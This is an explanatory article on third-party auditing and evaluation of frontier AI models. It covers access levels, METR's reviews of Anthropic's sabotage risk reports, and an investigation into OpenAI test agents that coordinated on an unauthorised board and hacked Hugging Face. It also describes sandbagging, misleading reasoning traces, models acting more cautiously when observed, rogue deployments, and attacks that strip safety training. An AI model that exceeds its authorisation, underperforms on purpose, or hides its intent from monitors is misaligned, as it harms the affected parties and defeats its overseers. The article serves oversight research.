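# Third-party AI auditing and public participation in the design of AI evaluations

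## Third-party evaluation of AI and the people involved

Third-party evaluation of AI is the testing and checking of AI systems, and of the companies behind them, by people who neither built the systems nor intend to buy or deploy them. Most of the current debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies publish claims about the safety of their models, but much of the evidence stays inside the company, which has a commercial interest in interpreting it favourably. Legislators, customers and insurers therefore want outsiders to check it. The value of an outside evaluation depends on what the evaluators see, who chose and paid them, and who decided what they should look for. The public may have a claim to take part in that last decision, alongside the company and the state.

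### Terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does to people who use it or are subject to it. An audit is a broader, independent check of a company's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard, and it ends in a reported conclusion. An auditor may run evaluations, but may also read internal records and question staff. In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. Certification is a formal statement that a product or an organisation meets a standard. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI policy, groups all of these under assurance, the process of assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result.

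Testing an AI system can be compared to testing an electric kettle. The manufacturer does first-party testing when it tests the kettle in its own laboratory. A supermarket chain that tries a sample before placing a large order is a second party, and a laboratory with no stake in the sale is a third party. If the laboratory's staff measure how hot the handle gets, they are running an evaluation. If they boil the kettle dry and yank the cord to see whether they can start a fire, they are red teaming. If they visit the factory to check whether the quality records match what happens on the production line, they are conducting an audit. The safety mark on the box is the certification.

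Testing an AI model differs from testing a kettle in two ways. A kettle stays the same after the laboratory tests it, while developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Anyone can also buy a kettle and take it apart, but developers don't sell access to much of what matters about a frontier model.

A third party may still have close ties to the company it checks. Bogen (2025), director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil-liberties nonprofit, rates assessors' independence as low, medium or high. Partnership on AI likewise separates professionals contracted by a developer from independent bodies such as universities and civil society groups.

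Outside assessors also do different jobs. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, distinguishes three. In confirmation, assessors check how the developer ran its tests and whether the conclusions follow. In robustness work, they apply methods of their own choosing. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Supplementation may be useful to the developer, but it gives the public little reason to believe a safety claim, because the assessors are not checking one.

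### The decisions in one evaluation

If a developer is about to release a model that might help a novice build a biological weapon, someone has to decide to test for that and define in advance what result would be alarming. At present the developer usually decides. The Frontier Model Forum says developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the timing and depth to the company. A government can take over the decision by writing a standard. The public can share in it if a government or company asks people which harms worry them and uses the answers.

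Evaluators next need access to the AI system, which the developer may grant by contract or be required by law to provide. They can also test the public product without permission, but then they see only what ordinary users see.

The people who run a test make choices that determine much of the result. In the Forum's example, a set of questions about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology but reveal little about the ability to make a weapon. The tester may be a contractor, a nonprofit or a government body. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers fixed safety problems the two bodies had found. University researchers and volunteers can also run tests, within the limits of their access.

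Funding for third-party evaluation can come from the developer, taxpayers or donors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to handle funding and accreditation because, it argues, safety claims still rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, given the work of the government institutes, but the claim is true of most of the field.

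Someone then decides what to make public. A contract may give the developer the right to review the text before publication. A state could instead require publication, or require that a regulator receive the full version. Researchers who have signed no contract can publish what they like.

The final decision is what to do about a bad result, and without a law the developer alone makes it. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen's view that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Such tools would include a regulator with the power to stop a release, customers who refuse to buy, and insurers who refuse to provide coverage.

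Different actors can control different steps of the same evaluation. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the advocacy group Fathom promotes a model in which the government sets standards for outcomes and licensed private "independent verification organisations" check whether AI systems meet them. Companies opt in, so developers decide whether their systems are checked against the government's definition of what counts as safe. A 2026 Illinois law instead makes audits compulsory.

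### Early proposals, and practice at the end of 2025

Proposals for outside audits predate the current concern with frontier models. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation, and argued that audits would not make AI companies accountable unless the institutions around those audits were designed too. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini studied people who were already auditing algorithms, and recommended compulsory independent audits, disclosure of the main findings, and direct involvement of the people a system is most likely to harm.

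Three years later, the field still had few settled rules. *Going pro* (2025), a study of the assurance profession by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found that the field was fragmented and most efforts were ad hoc.

Brundage and colleagues give the fullest description of practice with frontier models, as of December 2025. Most evaluators had black-box access, meaning that they could only send inputs and read outputs, as any user can. A few had early or deeper access. Developers and evaluators worked under confidential, ad hoc contracts that regulators and the public usually could not read. Tests were one-off, and companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders test again. The reports that developers published with their models sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them and often omitted the methods. Evaluators focused almost entirely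 on what models can do and, increasingly, how they tend to behave. They seldom examined how companies make decisions about safety. Participation was voluntary, and only a few developers took part extensively.

The paper defines frontier AI auditing as requiring deep access to non-public information, and by that definition it did not yet exist. Some of the paper's more than forty authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that test frontier models. Their first-hand knowledge of the restrictions makes the description credible, but their recommendations would also expand their own field.

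### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on "sabotage risk", the danger that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, might contribute to a later catastrophe. The review came closer to an audit than most, and Brundage and colleagues count it among the first to reach the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much confidence an audit can give. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents the exercise as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might impose later, and rates the risk from Anthropic's models of summer 2025 as very low but not quite negligible. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the report's argument and on the passages that the company planned to black out.

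METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the review process. From 20 August, a small METR team could read the report both with and without redactions. Anthropic also gave METR a review by one of its internal teams, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind a decision that Claude Opus 4 fell below one of the company's danger thresholds. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its judgement would rest on, for instance that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one.

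The checklist led to changes in the report. Opus 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic relied partly on reading that reasoning to spot bad intentions. This method is less informative if training rewards a model for reasoning that merely looks innocent. Anthropic first replied that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic need not have been dishonest to make this mistake about its own model, and it found the mistake because an outsider had a reason to press the point.

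METR published its conclusions on 28 October 2025. It agreed that the risk was very low and listed three significant and nine minor issues. An earlier draft had listed six and seventeen, but Anthropic had since dealt with many of them. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue misaligned aims almost by instinct, without writing them down, and might recognise a test without showing it. METR judged this unlikely in a model with such limited capabilities.

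Several points still rested on trust. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation went into training. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, and had completed one such interview by the time of publication. The answers remain private. Anthropic also checked the review before it was published, under a non-disclosure agreement and with the informal understanding that it would look only for leaks of confidential material. METR says Anthropic changed nothing, but readers cannot confirm this independently.

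In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time it said that several supporting claims were weak without further analysis, and that Anthropic's tests had missed some mildly misaligned behaviour. It was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is not available before release, when a review could still stop the model from being deployed. In May METR (2026) reviewed the section on the dangers of automated research and development in a broader Anthropic risk report.

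### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators were to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

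Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spending a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. According to Redwood, OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and writing, and let the investigators run AI models at unusually high volume to review them. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face.

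The 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account. It states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Redwood called the exercise an excellent precedent. The exercise was much faster than what Brundage and colleagues had described eight months earlier, and it gave much more access to raw evidence.

It is weaker as a precedent for accountability. OpenAI had not known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so an obvious subject for an investigator is why the company failed to notice and how it responded. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of what happened before the attack and in the days after it. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, whereas an official investigator of an air crash decides how far back to look.

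### The turn to embedded evaluators

The break-in also strengthened the complaint that outsiders test models too late. Until recently, they often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, wants outsiders to work inside the company with the same access as an employee.

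Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered something close to this on 12 September 2026. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the offer included access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and a right to publish. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding for being unfavourable. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

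Embedding also has drawbacks. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, on auditors who get a desk and a badge, go to the Friday drinks, and become reluctant to criticise people who are now almost friends. An evaluator who appears to the model to be an employee might also see slightly better behaviour than the public will. In experiments at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models answered somewhat more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company.

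In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, issued AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations (Transluce, *Governance*). Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In September 2026, an open letter with more than 200 signatories urged all frontier developers to embed evaluators. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before deployment.

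Compared with December 2025, a handful of organisations have deeper access, and some checks are now repeated or start earlier. Companies still choose most of their assessors and negotiate the terms with them, and a pledge does not prevent this.

### What a working system would need

Brundage and colleagues set out eight design principles for a mature system:

1. Auditors should cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, failures of information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.
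2. They should examine the whole company, including its governance and the models it uses only internally.
3. Every audit should state how much assurance it gives.
4. Access should be deep enough to support the conclusions and secure enough to protect the company's secrets.
5. Conclusions should carry conditions, and should lapse when those conditions no longer hold.
6. Auditors should be expert and independent, which calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement, and a waiting period for people moving between audit and industry jobs.
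7. Auditors should choose their own methods and measures. Companies may correct factual errors but may not influence conclusions.
8. Reports should follow a standard structure, with a summary or redacted version for the public and the full text for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

CDT published its own list of eight factors in September 2026. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could miss the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than it protects anyone else. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that assessors still find it notoriously hard to build tests that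 reliably measure what they intend, a worry that Brundage and colleagues share.

The two differ most over whose AI needs checking. Brundage and colleagues cover only frontier developers, because they reason that fixing an underlying model improves every product built on it. They tested their risk categories against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, and found that the categories covered every case except those that involved no frontier AI or did no very serious harm. A small vendor's hiring tool would be outside this scope even if it wrongly rejected many applicants. CDT includes simple systems in ordinary use, and it objects that industry proposals may miss harms to civil rights and liberties because they focus on catastrophe.

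The eight principles do not specify what must happen when an auditor finds a serious fault. Brundage and colleagues leave that to regulation, purchasing rules and insurance, while Bogen holds that the value of outside testing depends on it. The principles also do not give affected people a part in choosing what auditors look for, which Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini asked for in 2022.

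## Access to models and company records

Outside evaluators with black-box access see only a model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access extends to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust in training, and to everything the model computes with them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers company records such as code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. An evaluator may have extensive access of one kind and none of another.

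### Black-box access

Black-box testing works well for showing that a model can do something harmful. If the model writes a working computer virus, the evaluator doesn't need to look inside the model. Showing that a model can't do something is much harder. Suppose a model fails all 300 questions drawn at random from a large pool. A standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of trials, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model would succeed on no more than about 1% of the pool. But an attacker keeps rephrasing a question until something works, and the pool contains only the kinds of question that the evaluator thought of.

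The public version of a model also shows only part of what the model can do. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they often add classifiers, separate programs that block suspicious inputs and outputs. When the product refuses, an ordinary user can't tell whether the training or a classifier was responsible, or whether the model could have answered. The developer can solve this by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which has had no training to refuse, and by letting the evaluator switch the classifiers off. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts this as black-box access too, since the evaluator still sees only outputs. Tests on the helpful-only version show what could happen if the safeguards failed, but the evaluator also needs the ordinary version to test how easily they fail.

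Many models write out their reasoning, and the raw text helps an evaluator distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that refuses or holds back. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But this reasoning is still model output, and Casper and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations of their answers did not match how they had reached them. So although a plan to cheat in the reasoning is strong evidence of a problem, finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

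### Grey-box and white-box access

To find out how often a model gives a certain answer, a black-box evaluator has to ask many times and count. With access to the model's probabilities, the evaluator can estimate the frequency more precisely from fewer queries. Similarly, classifier scores show whether a filter blocked a prompt by a wide or narrow margin. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safeguards, along with scores, design details and known weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this collaboration as voluntary.

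Evaluators can learn more if the company lets them fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on their own examples. Developers try to remove harmful abilities by training, but the model may only learn not to display them. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If brief fine-tuning brings out an ability, the model probably already had it, unless the examples taught it the answers. Casper and colleagues group fine-tuning with white-box methods, while Charnock and colleagues treat ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box and reserve "white-box" for evaluators who can also rewrite the loss function, the formula whose value training reduces.

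White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An evaluator can compute gradients, which indicate how slight changes to each part of the input would change the model's output, and use them, rather than guesswork, to find a prompt that makes the model fail. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to try them, but attackers can still find them. Researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by building them on openly available models and then trying them on the closed ones.

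The evaluator can also study or alter activations, the intermediate values that a model computes on its way to an answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box tester who wants to show that a model doesn't pander to users' politics can only collect conversations in which it didn't. With white-box access, the tester could train a classifier to predict from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model is much less likely to treat the two groups differently. However, methods for interpreting activations are imperfect, and a search may fail only because the evaluator used the wrong tool.

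Even with full access to one model, an auditor needs information about the company to establish whether it will release that same version and whether it has another, more dangerous model.

### Company records, staff and time

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and logs of decisions, and to interview the relevant staff. They also want auditors to check records of how the company used its computing power, which could reveal an undisclosed large training run. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

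Company records become more important when tests stop being informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company based its judgement of the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees. An outsider who could only query the model could not assess that evidence. They would need to know whom Anthropic surveyed, what it asked them and how much their answers differed.

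METR also relied on company records in an early 2026 exercise with four companies. It investigated whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. This depends partly on how the companies use and monitor their own agents, so they gave METR non-public information about both. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. But any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

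The Frontier Model Forum points out that documents describe how a safeguard should work, and that it may work differently under stress. Testing doesn't have this weakness. Interviews can reveal some of these gaps, but only if staff know about them and are willing to talk.

Evaluators also need time. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and try obvious attacks, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. A longer period causes delay, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

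### The argument over black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, voluntary outside audits of the leading closed models had mostly been black-box, as far as the public knew. Some companies wanted audits to stay black-box. In 2021 Google had told EU legislators that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

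Casper and colleagues argued that a model accepts too many possible inputs for any set of queries to cover. Black-box testers also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. Their results depend heavily on which inputs they choose, and a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers without correcting the underlying fault. When testers do find a problem, they learn little about its cause. Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors should always state what access they had, and that audits meant to provide more scrutiny need white-box and outside-the-box access.

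*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later in 2024, argues for black-box tests because they measure what the system does, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. It calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since a minimum may still be insufficient.

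The best later evidence comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). The researchers tested 8 methods of "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model, and 9 safety-trained models. They used 11 kinds of attack to bring the suppressed abilities back. Some attacks changed only the prompt, and others tampered with the model's weights or activations. The success of some of the tampering attacks was correlated with the success of held-out prompt attacks. An evaluator who can tamper with a model therefore learns something about untried prompts, where black-box testing is weakest.

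These results concern models whose weights researchers already had. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had piloted white-box testing on a closed model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say in *Double Blind Evals* that many evaluators do receive weights for some high-stakes work, though these tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. The two accounts are probably compatible if "external" excludes those people. It seems clear that white-box methods find more faults, but there is no good public evidence of how many more they would find in a current frontier model.

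### The January 2026 taxonomy

The EU Code promises evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues try to make the term concrete by distinguishing access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three Access Levels, each of which includes what the previous one provides.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
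|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; helpful-only version; copies saved during training; reasoning traces; classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning; output probabilities; control over how the model selects words; classifier responses | Full activations and gradients; custom loss functions; direct access to classifiers |
| Information | System prompt; list of safeguards and how well they perform; dual-use topics in the training data; company's statements about its own tests | Detailed test methods; non-public settings for tools | Full internal reports and transcripts; breakdown of training data; rules for employees' access |
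| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the result |

One kind of access can't fully replace another. Some backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, are very hard to find by querying the model, even if the evaluator has read all the training data. Thousands of pages of documents are also of little use to an evaluator who has only a week to review them.

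The mapping onto the Code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation. For example, for monitoring after release, the Code requires developers to give outside evaluators a model's reasoning traces and its least restricted version. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should probably get the same access before release, since the security risks are similar. This is sensible, but a company could disagree. They also warn that meeting a "best practice" standard may not be enough to comply. Level 1 already demands more than much of what companies do, since evaluators of major models have had one week instead of four.

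### How a negative result changes with access

An evaluator testing the claim that a model can't give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon might first try the public product. If it refuses every question, the evaluator can conclude only that those prompts did not get past the safeguards. The model might still contain all the information the novice needs.

The developer then supplies a helpful-only version with the classifiers off. This version answers, but experts judge the answers too vague or inaccurate to be useful. This is evidence about the model's ability, but the poor answers might also come from bad prompting, a lack of tools such as web search, or sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Reasoning traces can help separate these explanations. If a trace contains the correct method but the final answer leaves it out, the negative result was false.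 If the model tries several approaches and gets stuck, the negative result is more believable.

Output probabilities may show that the model was closer to succeeding than its test result suggests. For example, the model might give the correct option a probability of 30% at one critical step and a wrong one 50%. A test that records only the most likely answer would count this as a failure. But someone who samples ten answers has about a 97% chance of seeing the correct one at least once, since the chance of missing it every time is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. This matters only if a novice could recognise the correct answer among the others.

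Next, the evaluator fine-tunes the model on biology problems that don't contain the answers to the test. If its score rises sharply, the earlier tests underestimated the model's ability. This would be especially worrying if customers can fine-tune the model themselves, or if someone might steal the weights. If the score stays low after a serious effort, the evaluator has a rough upper limit on what the model can do. With white-box access, the evaluator can also manipulate the activations and search them for signs of the missing knowledge. If this finds nothing either, several methods with different weaknesses support the claim that the model lacks the knowledge, but they don't prove it, because no current method can list all the knowledge a model contains.

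The company's records could overturn or support the result. An internal test in which the model succeeded would outweigh any number of external tests in which it failed, and a deployment log could confirm that the evaluator had tested the version the company released. More access can also correct a false alarm, because an evaluator with time to repeat a test may find that an impressive answer was a fluke.

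What counts as "serious help" depends on whether a novice could carry out the model's instructions in a real laboratory. Evaluators cannot determine this from access to the model alone, however extensive, so they also need to study people using it.

### Keeping secrets during an evaluation

A company can keep sensitive material on its own premises and bring the evaluators there. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. METR and Redwood Research worked this way when they spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Brundage and colleagues also suggest lending auditors monitored laptops and using "clean teams", as companies do in mergers. Members of a clean team see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of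 interest.

Non-disclosure agreements are cheap, familiar and easy to combine with other safeguards. They make leaks punishable but don't prevent them, and they can keep findings from the public. An agreement therefore needs to protect trade secrets without covering conclusions just because they are unwelcome.

Evaluators can also work remotely through an interface that runs their analyses on the company's servers. OpenAI has long let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 this way without giving them the weights. Casper and colleagues propose a broader version, "de facto white-box" access, which would allow every technique that full white-box access allows except copying the weights. In one variant, the company gives auditors a mock model on which to write their tests, then runs the tests on the real model. Some results reveal more than they seem to. For example, the product of a model's weights and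 its activations may be enough to reconstruct the weights. Somebody would have to settle disputes over requests for such results, and how to build an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open research question.

None of these methods protects the evaluator's secrets from the company. If a developer can read the test questions, it may train on them, even by accident. Cryptographic and hardware-based methods are meant to protect both sides' secrets.

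### The double-blind pilots

In August 2026 Google announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the weights of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and that Google could not see their questions. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used unpublished safety prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools, provided the software. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the model's responses either.

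The method relies on a secure enclave, a part of a computer that its operator can't look into. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, and the chip uses keys to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the running software, called an attestation. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in which the developer and the evaluator each compare this fingerprint with the one they expect. Because most of the software is open source, either side can rebuild it and check that the fingerprints match. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions only after this comparison. No code runs until both have approved it. If one side wants to hide part of its code, the system restricts the hidden part to a list of functions that can't send data out. The evaluator receives the overall scores, and the enclave shuts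 down.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer could defeat the system by colluding, and that the lowest layers of the chip's software are closed. Evaluators therefore still have to trust the two companies not to collude against them. The pilot ran on Google's own cloud, which made the cloud provider also the company under evaluation, so a sceptical evaluator would want to repeat the exercise on someone else's computers.

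The pilot went well beyond a 2024 trial described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. In that trial, staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) used GPT-2, an open model that OpenAI released in 2019, as a stand-in for Anthropic's own model. The test was five rows of a public biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a related social media project from 2023, in which outside researchers used OpenMined's tools to study private viewing data from Dailymotion, a French video platform. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

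The overhead in computing time seems low. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, although this figure comes from a 2023 source and not from the pilot. They don't estimate the cost of the labour, which was probably the larger expense. OpenMined had worked on the software for nearly a decade, and Google's security, legal and engineering staff all took part in the pilot. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit lasting a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more.

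Double-blind testing makes a score more trustworthy, but the pilot did not give evaluators deeper access. They sent prompts to a fairly small model and got scores, which is still black-box testing. An enclave could in principle also run white-box analyses. Charnock and colleagues also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it. They caution that privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations.

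### The RUSI framework

In May 2026 a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a guide to the security risks of outside access. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, including people from frontier developers. Google supported the project.

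Its main product is a matrix that rates each type of access for each type of risk. The access types range from ordinary queries to the ability to change a model's weights. The risks include theft of the model, reconstruction of the methods behind it, tampering, accidental exposure, and accounts that stay open after the work ends. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access. The ability to modify a model has the worst ratings, with "high" for tampering, bypassing safeguards, use of the model in real attacks, and accounts that stay open. Permission to read the weights rates "high" for theft and accidental exposure. Ordinary queries are among the safest types of access, but they still rate "high" for bypassing safeguards.

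The matrix is useful because it breaks a general worry about access into specific risks. For each risk, Hurel and colleagues list controls and who is responsible for them. For example, developers should make credentials expire automatically, and both sides should agree on how to report a breach. Hurel and colleagues also recommend a shared vocabulary, common security practices, and regular revision of the matrix as evidence comes in.

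Hurel and colleagues say that the ratings are expert judgements, and many of the incidents they cite did not involve outside evaluators. The clearest relevant case is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. On-site work, remote interfaces or enclaves would each have let the researchers study the model without receiving copies.

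A shared vocabulary may also take time to develop. Hurel and colleagues adopt the three Access Levels of Charnock and colleagues, but place raw reasoning traces and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) at Level 2, whereas the original taxonomy places both at Level 1. A company and an evaluator who agreed on "Level 1 access" could therefore mean different things by it.

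### The developers' case for limits

Developers' strongest objection to deeper access is the risk of theft. A company can't recall leaked weights, and whoever has them can remove the safeguards. Partial access carries some risk too, because researchers have used output probabilities to work out part of a commercial model's internal structure. Evaluators who find ways around a safeguard end up with a list of its weaknesses, and those who work for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", and to show that they can protect sensitive material before they get it. It adds that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

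Casper and colleagues reply that companies already trust their employees with the same secrets, and that employees may be the greater risk because developers constantly recruit from one another. They concede that it is unclear whether a company could hold visiting auditors to its rules as firmly as its own staff. They argue more convincingly that evaluators can do almost all white-box work without taking a copy of the weights. Fear of theft is a good reason to refuse a copy, but a much weaker reason to refuse a longer testing period or an interview about how the company decided to release a model.

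Security risks are also easily confused with embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues list damage to a company's reputation as a security risk, in case worrying behaviour became public. A company may well fear this, but outside evaluations are partly meant to expose such behaviour.

The other main objection is staff time. Employees have to prepare documents, set up secure systems and answer questions, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard terms would shorten negotiations and that a single liaison could handle requests. They also argue that because companies already volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits of wider access might outweigh the burden. This doesn't follow, because a company may find a brief black-box test worthwhile but a month of white-box work too demanding. Still, they think frontier developers could clearly provide Level 2 access today.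 That seems right, as companies have already provided much of it in separate cases.

### Researchers without an invitation

Many people who test AI models have no agreement with the developer. They use the public product, and their access depends on its terms of service. These terms often forbid attempts to get around the safeguards, which red teaming involves. A developer's misuse monitors may not distinguish a researcher from a criminal, so the researcher can lose their account halfway through a project. Researchers who break the terms may also worry about a lawsuit.

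In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). To stop criminals from claiming the same protection, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or offer an independent appeal against a ban. Some developers already ran access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute because the company decides who gets in.

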